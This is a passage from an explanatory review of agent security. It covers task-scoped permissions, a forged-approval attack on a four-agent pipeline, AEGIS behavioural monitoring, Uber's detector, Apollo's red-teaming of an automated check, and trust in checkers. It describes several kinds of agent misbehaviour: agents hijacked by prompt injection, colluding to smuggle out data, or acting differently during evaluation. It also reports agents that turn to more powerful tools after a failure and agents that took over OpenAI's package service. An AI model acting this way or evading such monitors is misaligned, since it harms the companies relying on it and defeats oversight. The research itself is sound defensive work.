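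The four agents can still cooperate by exchanging fixed fields. The purchasing agent might send the finance agent a supplier number, an item number, a quantity and a price, and ordinary software would check these against the purchase order. A false price within the permitted range could still get through, but there would be no field for an instruction to change a bank account.

Separating the agents this way makes them less useful. A single agent could read a supplier's email offering faster delivery for a deposit, check the warehouse stock and the remaining budget, and suggest whether to accept. The form that the separate agents use has no field for such an offer, so a person has to deal with it. If the company places 500 orders a week and 10% of them don't fit the form, at ten minutes each that is more than eight hours of work a week. That much work is reasonable for keeping an intruder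 out of the payment system, but it would be harder to justify for agents that book meeting rooms.

Network rules also need to distinguish an agent from other programs on the same computer, which rules based on the computer's network address cannot do. Akamai, which sells segmentation software, recommends tying the rules to a program's cryptographic identity. A company could then let its warehouse agent into a segment without admitting the other programs on the same computer. A hijacked warehouse agent would still get in, because its identity would still match the rule.

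### NIST's project on agent identity

Companies that want to build such a system have general advice but few tested designs. NIST, which published the seven tenets, plans to provide a tested design through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. As a first step, Booth and colleagues published a concept paper on 5 February 2026.

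Booth and colleagues want to find out how far existing identity standards can serve agents. The candidates include OAuth, which many online services already use to issue access tokens; SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities; and SCIM, which could create an agent's accounts on several systems and remove them when the company retires the agent. They also ask how to link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them, how an agent might convey the intent of an action, and what could limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds.

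The project would cover agents that work inside a company, such as office assistants, security agents and agents that write and release software. It would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. This makes the project more manageable, because a company can register and monitor its own agents. However, a procurement agent may soon deal with suppliers' agents, which the company cannot put under its own rules.

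Comments closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk scheduled for 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the project as a planned one. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for super intelligence, replaces the earlier "AI") announces a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. A draft project description is still to come, and the practice guide that NIST wants to produce would follow later, so companies deploying agents now will have to make most of these decisions without the guide.

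In a separate, faster NIST inquiry, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for information about agent security in January. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reported the answers in May. Respondents widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

### Do the principles need a new form?

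Howard argues in *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* (2026) that zero trust can cover agents as it is, because a strategy built on sound principles does not need a rewrite whenever a new technology appears. He regards "least agency", which means limiting what an agent can do and setting how closely a person watches it, as an extension of least privilege. The agencies also place agents within existing frameworks, although their restriction of agents to low-risk tasks suggests that they do not yet trust those frameworks to handle riskier ones.

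The Hugging Face break-in supports this view, since most of the mistakes behind it were familiar. But the principles are hard to apply. Resilient Cyber points out that companies have spent most of a decade trying to introduce zero trust for people and conventional software. An agent deployed before they finish may get access to an old internal network where nothing checks its requests.

Anthropic and Microsoft say that zero trust principles still hold for agents but that companies need to apply them in new ways. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) calls for cryptographic identities, permissions for each task, protection of the agent's memory and a response fast enough to counter automated attackers. It warns that traditional access controls will not stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions. Microsoft's *New tools and guidance* (March 2026) compares manipulated agents to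 "double agents" and recommends continuously evaluating an agent's behaviour as well as its identity.

Both companies sell AI agents and security products. Howard criticises Anthropic's full guide for having no named authors or references and for attaching tips about Claude Code to well-known practices, but he calls its security content competent. He also praises its test of whether a proposed defence makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Sean Connelly, one of Rose's co-authors on the seven tenets, recommended the guide and singled out this test. Howard objects that tedious defences still have some value because attackers' agents cost money to run. This is true, but spending a few hundred dollars on attempts would not deter someone who hoped to steal $300,000.

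Howard and Microsoft disagree less than their titles suggest, since Microsoft also says its three principles are not new. Both would probably give the procurement agent similar permissions. Their more important disagreement is about how much a company learns from checking an agent's identity.

Several companies want to give behaviour more weight. At a security conference in March 2026, Jeetu Patel of Cisco called for a move from access control to "action control", and his colleague Matt Caulfield told VentureBeat that companies should scrutinise every action an agent attempts. Cequence's *Dr. Zero Trust and Anthropic agree* (2026) recommends putting more priority on checking whether an agent's behaviour fits its assigned job than on verifying its identity. Cisco and Cequence both sell security products, so they benefit if customers decide their current controls are inadequate. But their criticism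 is correct for a hijacked agent, which can pass identity checks because its identity is genuine.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* proposes requiring agents to pass a behavioural safety certification before they act in sensitive settings. The Box Commons is a trade association in formation, and its proposal would link certification to insurance. Certification could keep out badly designed agents, but it reflects how an agent behaved during a test. An attacker may hijack the agent later, and the agencies warn that agents may act differently during evaluation.

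A company that checks its agents' behaviour still needs to give each agent an identity, because when an alarm goes off it has to know which agent caused it, who gave that agent the task and which tokens to cancel. OpenAI notes that stopping an agent does not cancel the tokens it has already received, and that cancelling a token does not stop work already under way.

A monitor also needs a precise description of the task to compare the agent's behaviour with. The procurement agent's job includes changing contracts and approving payments, so a monitor that had only the agent's job description might accept a fraudulent payment. If it also had the details of a manager's request for 30 chairs from a particular supplier at no more than $1,900, it could reject a payment to anyone else. The monitor would have to get those details directly from the request, because a hijacked agent could supply false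 ones.

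## Tests of task-limited permissions and behaviour checks

Under the official guidance, companies should limit each agent's permissions, check its actions independently and monitor its behaviour. Three studies from autumn 2026 each tested one of these measures. All three assume that an attacker may already control an agent, and measure how much harm that agent could still do.

### Permissions cut to each task

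An office agent often gets every permission its user's job might require. While it summarises a contract, it may also be able to search the customer database and send email outside the company. Anyone who hijacked it could do the same. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a system in which software outside the agent decides which permissions a task needs before it starts, then gives the agent credentials for only those permissions.

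The software grants a permission only if it passes three checks. A fixed list sets the maximum permissions for each department's agents. A classifier, which is a small language model, predicts from the task description which permissions the task needs. A few rules forbid risky combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending requests to outside websites.

Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* uses a dataset of 600 invented tasks at a fictional company with six departments, along with the permissions each task needs. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested the system on the other 100. Each of the 15 possible permissions counts for one to three points depending on its risk, and an agent that holds all of them has an exposure of 31 points.

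| Checks in use | Exposure removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department list | 27.9% | 2 of 100 |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21 of 100 |
| Department list and classifier | 84.4% | 23 of 100 |
| All three | 84.4% | 23 of 100 |

The exposure figure counts every permission the system withheld, including those the task needed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100% despite being useless. Still, the classifier left the average task with 4.9 points of exposure, only about 0.5 of which came from permissions the task didn't need. A hijacker could still misuse the permissions a task does need, such as the procurement agent's permission to pay a supplier.

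Noyan tested the system only on legitimate tasks, 600 in all, and did not attack it. The design trusts the classifier, the service that issues credentials and the software that assigns tasks. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much access if an attacker had tampered with the task description. The 84% figure therefore describes what an agent can reach when the description is intact, and can't be used to estimate how many attacks would fail.

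The rules against combining permissions had no additional effect because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan removed the classifier to test whether the rules would work as a backup. Without it, the rules reduced exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one permission from the forbidden pair. A rule that blocked the agent only when it tried to use the second permission would have let those tasks continue, but Noyan has not tested one.

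### When a task loses a permission it needs

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a system fit for real use should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of its grants should be correct, averaged across permissions. No version of the system met both conditions. The small classifier withheld a needed permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23%. At the same settings, Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%.

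More precise permissions would probably help more than a better classifier. A single permission to read databases accounted for 34% of the remaining excess risk, because it covered both harmless and confidential data. *SkillScope* (2026) also supports more precise restrictions. Only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks still worked when the researchers removed excess privileges from agents' add-on skills, but all 249 worked when they restricted particular actions instead.

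An agent that lacks a permission its task needs either fails or asks a person for it. A company whose agents handle 1,000 tasks a day would get about 230 such requests at Noyan's rate, and people are bad at judging them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among routine ones, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

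The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also defending its decision to replace most prompts with that automated check. Even so, the gap is large. If staff approve nearly every request for an extra permission, a hijacked agent can regain many of the permissions the classifier withheld.

An agent should not grant itself a missing permission. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that many quickly turned to more powerful tools after a failure, even though a less powerful one would have been enough. An agent may respond to a missing permission in the same way, so the limit has to be somewhere the agent can't change it.

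### A forged approval in a team of four agents

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) studies how far one compromised agent can affect the others. In the system tested, a Supervisor passes each task to a Researcher, which gathers information. A Validator approves or refuses the task, and an Executor carries out approved tasks on a database of 1,000 email records. The researchers wrote 60 tasks, including 24 that the Executor should never perform, and ran each task three times per attack.

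Two checks protect the Executor. It needs a signed token that is valid once, for one task, and shows that the Validator approved the request. It also consults a policy, enforced by conventional software, that lists which actions are allowed on which data.

One attack replaced the Validator with a program that forged approvals and held the key for signing tokens. The Executor carried out every unsafe task without the checks and none with them, although the Validator remained compromised.

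The researchers then tried each check alone. The policy stopped every unsafe task, but the token stopped none because the attacker could sign forged approvals with the real key. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for signed messages between agents, points out that a valid signature does not show that the signer was right. A thermometer, for example, can sign a false reading. Tokens should still stop an attacker who lacks the key, but Safin and colleagues did not test that case.

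The other attack placed a forged approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. This never led to an unsafe action, even without the two checks, because the Validator found the claim suspicious. But the Validator also refused about half of the legitimate tasks, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the company's work would have succeeded.

To reduce this, the researchers added an Observer, which uses the same model to remove any claim that someone has already approved the task. The share of legitimate tasks that the system blocked fell from 49% to 7%. The Validator also became slightly less strict and approved an unsafe task in 3 of 72 trials, but the policy stopped all three.

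These results depend on a good policy. In most runs, Safin and colleagues copied the policy from the labels they used to score the tasks, so a perfect score shows only that the software enforced the policy it was given. They also wrote a separate list of allowed actions without using the labels, and it worked equally well. But the same group wrote both the list and the tasks, and the tasks covered only 13 kinds of action and ran on a single model. A company's agents would eventually attempt something its policy did not cover, and the policy would then have to block a legitimate task or risk allowing a harmful one.

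### AEGIS and behavioural attestation

Every action has to pass through the Executor. An agent on a shared scientific computer has no such single checkpoint, because it can open files, start programs and make network connections directly under its user's account. Li and colleagues built AEGIS, which monitors agents in this setting in four steps.

1. **Profile.** Each agent gets a list of the folders, network addresses and tools it may use, with limits on running time, memory and the amount of data it may read or send. AEGIS signs this profile and ties it to the agent's job number, so that nobody can swap in a more generous one.
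2. **Evidence.** A program on each machine records the files the agent opens, the connections it makes and the programs it starts. Once a second, it sends a signed report to a central verifier.
3. **Central check.** The verifier compares the reports with the profile. It also compares agents with one another and raises an alert if one writes to a file that another soon reads, unless their profiles allow this.
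4. **Response.** AEGIS slows the agent down after a minor violation and cuts off its access to shared files after a moderate one. It suspends the job for a severe violation. For a critical one, it ends the job and cancels the agent's credentials.

Li and colleagues call this behavioural attestation. Unlike ordinary attestation, which a hijacked agent can pass, it covers what the agent has done.

AEGIS was tested against four attacks. In three, the agent took in harmful instructions from a shared data file, a temporary folder or a compromised tool. In the fourth, two hijacked agents worked together to smuggle out data. On a real machine, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, typically after half a second. The delay came mainly from the one-second reporting interval. Reporting ten times a second cut the delay to about a twentieth of a second and still used less than half a percent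 of the processor's time.

The agents had typically sent out 50 to 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them. This is a trivial part of a scientific dataset, but many passwords and secret keys fit into 50 bytes. AEGIS responds after an action has happened, so Li and colleagues suggest stronger controls that act immediately for selected resources.

In a separate simulated test, AEGIS caught three of the four attacks without its list of known attack patterns, which is off by default, and all four with it. Li and colleagues conclude that the declared limits provide the main protection. Their other results make this less clear, because removing any one of the data volume limits, the detection of sensitive files or the comparison between agents also reduced the number caught to three, and a profile with only file path rules caught none.

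Catching each attack in the simulation thus depended on a different check. The checks may complement one another, or the researchers may have chosen attacks that suited the checks. The test can't show which, because the same team designed the checks and the attacks. AEGIS did catch more of these attacks than the alternatives. A filter for outgoing data, a log of file access and a strict sandbox each caught two, and a system that analysed one agent at a time caught none.

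The verifier cannot detect a hijacked agent that stays within its profile, so its effectiveness depends on how well the profile is written. AEGIS can use a language model to write the profile from a description of the task. This is convenient, but the profile may allow more than the task needs. Li and colleagues recommend that a person review it when the stakes are high.

### False alarms in real use

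AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 legitimate actions in six scientific workflows. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Even if AEGIS raised false alarms on 7% of legitimate actions, it would have about a 5% chance of raising none in 42, assuming the actions were independent. At that rate, agents that perform thousands of actions a day would set off hundreds of false alarms.

Rose and colleagues consider false alarms and missed attacks the biggest risk of automating security decisions. On a supercomputer, a false alarm could end a simulation that has been running for days. AEGIS's milder responses reduce this danger, provided it grades the violation correctly.

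Uber has much more experience with false alarms. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that the company had run for more than ten months, on over 7,200 computers with more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. It records the user's request and the agent's reasoning and tool use. One language model quickly screens each session, and a second investigates anything suspicious, looking up a tool's source code or the company's rules if necessary.

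In a test with 260 harmless tasks and 42 attacks, Uber's detector raised no false alarms but missed a third of the attacks. The team accepted the misses because every alarm can start an expensive investigation. The worst of the other detectors it tested flagged 40 of the 260 harmless tasks. At 10,000 sessions a day, that rate would produce about 1,500 false alarms daily. On the public AgentDojo benchmark, Uber's detector caught every attack but raised 3 false alarms in 93 tasks, which would produce more than 300 a day at the same volume.

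Attacks are also much rarer in real use than in a benchmark. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains an attack and the detector raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Staff would investigate about 100 false alarms for every real attack, and might begin to dismiss them without looking, much as Claude Code's users approve prompts.

Uber's program collects records once an hour, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face averaged more than 160 actions an hour. Hourly records are useful for working out what happened, but they usually come too late to stop it. Uber therefore has a separate component that immediately blocks agents from leaking passwords and keys, and 97.2% of its detections were correct.

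None of the three autumn studies tested its defence against an attacker who was free to adapt to it. Anthropic's test of its automated check came closer. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an AI safety company, two weeks to attack the check, then strengthened it and had Apollo test it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were also artificial, but Anthropic did not choose them.

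### Who checks the checker?

All three designs assume that the checking component is sound. Noyan trusts the classifier and the credential service, and Safin and colleagues trust the policy. Li and colleagues trust the verifier, the job scheduler, and the core of the operating system on every machine. This assumption is common in the field. *Bounded Agents* (2026), for example, states that its attacker cannot compromise the policy service, the gateway that enforces its decisions or the signing keys.

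The checker and its keys therefore form a new, smaller perimeter, with trusted components inside it and the agent outside. According to *SecureClaw* (2026), its guarantees mostly survive if an attacker takes over the software that runs the agent. But an attacker who controls the policy engine can approve forbidden actions, and if the attacker controls the component that carries out actions, nothing limits those actions any more.

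Attackers have already used a company's own security scanner to attack it. LiteLLM, which makes software that connects programs to many different AI models, used the scanner Trivy to look for flaws in its software before release. In March 2026, a month after the malicious Trivy editor extension, a compromised version of the scanner ran in LiteLLM's build system. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that the scanner shared an environment with the passwords for publishing LiteLLM's releases. The attackers used these passwords to publish two malicious versions, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* cites an estimate that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations.

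A checker can also fail without anyone taking it over. Rose and colleagues note that an administrator's mistake in the rules can disrupt a whole organisation, and that nothing can connect if the policy service goes offline. They recommend running copies of the service in several places and logging every change to the rules. Each copy needs protection, since an attacker might need to compromise only one.

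Even so, a small perimeter is much easier to defend than an office network like the architects'. The policy check in the four-agent study receives only the name of an action and the data it would affect, not the retrieved documents, so text planted in them can't reach it. Engineers can test such a program thoroughly, and few people need permission to change it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, recommends this approach. The paper treats the model as untrusted and relies on a small, purpose-built set of trusted components that no request can bypass. It warns that the agent may attack those components, so they have to withstand hostile requests. OpenAI's package service failed to withstand such requests, and the company's agents took it over.

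By this standard, the three checkers differ considerably. The policy in the four-agent study is the simplest. AEGIS's verifier can work from records of files and connections, but it depends on a privileged program on every machine. Noyan's classifier has to interpret ordinary language, which makes it the easiest to mislead. Uber's detector has a similar weakness because its models read text that may come from the attacker.

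A secure checker can still enforce a bad policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states that verifying whether a policy matches what users want is an open research problem.

### What independent layers add

A second checker can limit the damage if an attacker takes over the first, as long as the same break-in doesn't give access to both. *CONTINUITY* (2026) applies this idea to the keys that parts of an agent system use to sign their work, making each key valid for only one role. Someone who steals one stage's key can impersonate that stage, but still has to pass the other stages' checks. If someone steals a key that authorises tasks in the first place, all the guarantees that depend on it fail, so that key needs the strongest protection.

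Using a second language model as the extra checker may add less protection than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer, so two models can miss the same attack. For example, if each model misses 5% of attacks, and the second misses 40% of those that the first misses, 2% of attacks get past both. If their mistakes were independent, 0.25% would.

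The three measures work better together because they rely on different information. An attacker who took over the service that issues the procurement agent's credentials could give the agent permission to pay, but the finance system would still refuse to pay an account missing from its supplier records. A monitor on another machine could also raise an alarm if the agent opened files unrelated to the order.

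This protection would disappear if one administrator's password controlled all three systems. LiteLLM had a similar weakness. It is now moving its tests, security scans and publishing into separate environments, and replacing its permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones. An attacker who compromises the scanner should then be unable to steal publishing credentials from it.

None of the studies tested all three measures together. A company that tests them together should switch off each one in turn, as Noyan did with the classifier, because a backup can look useless while the measures in front of it are working.
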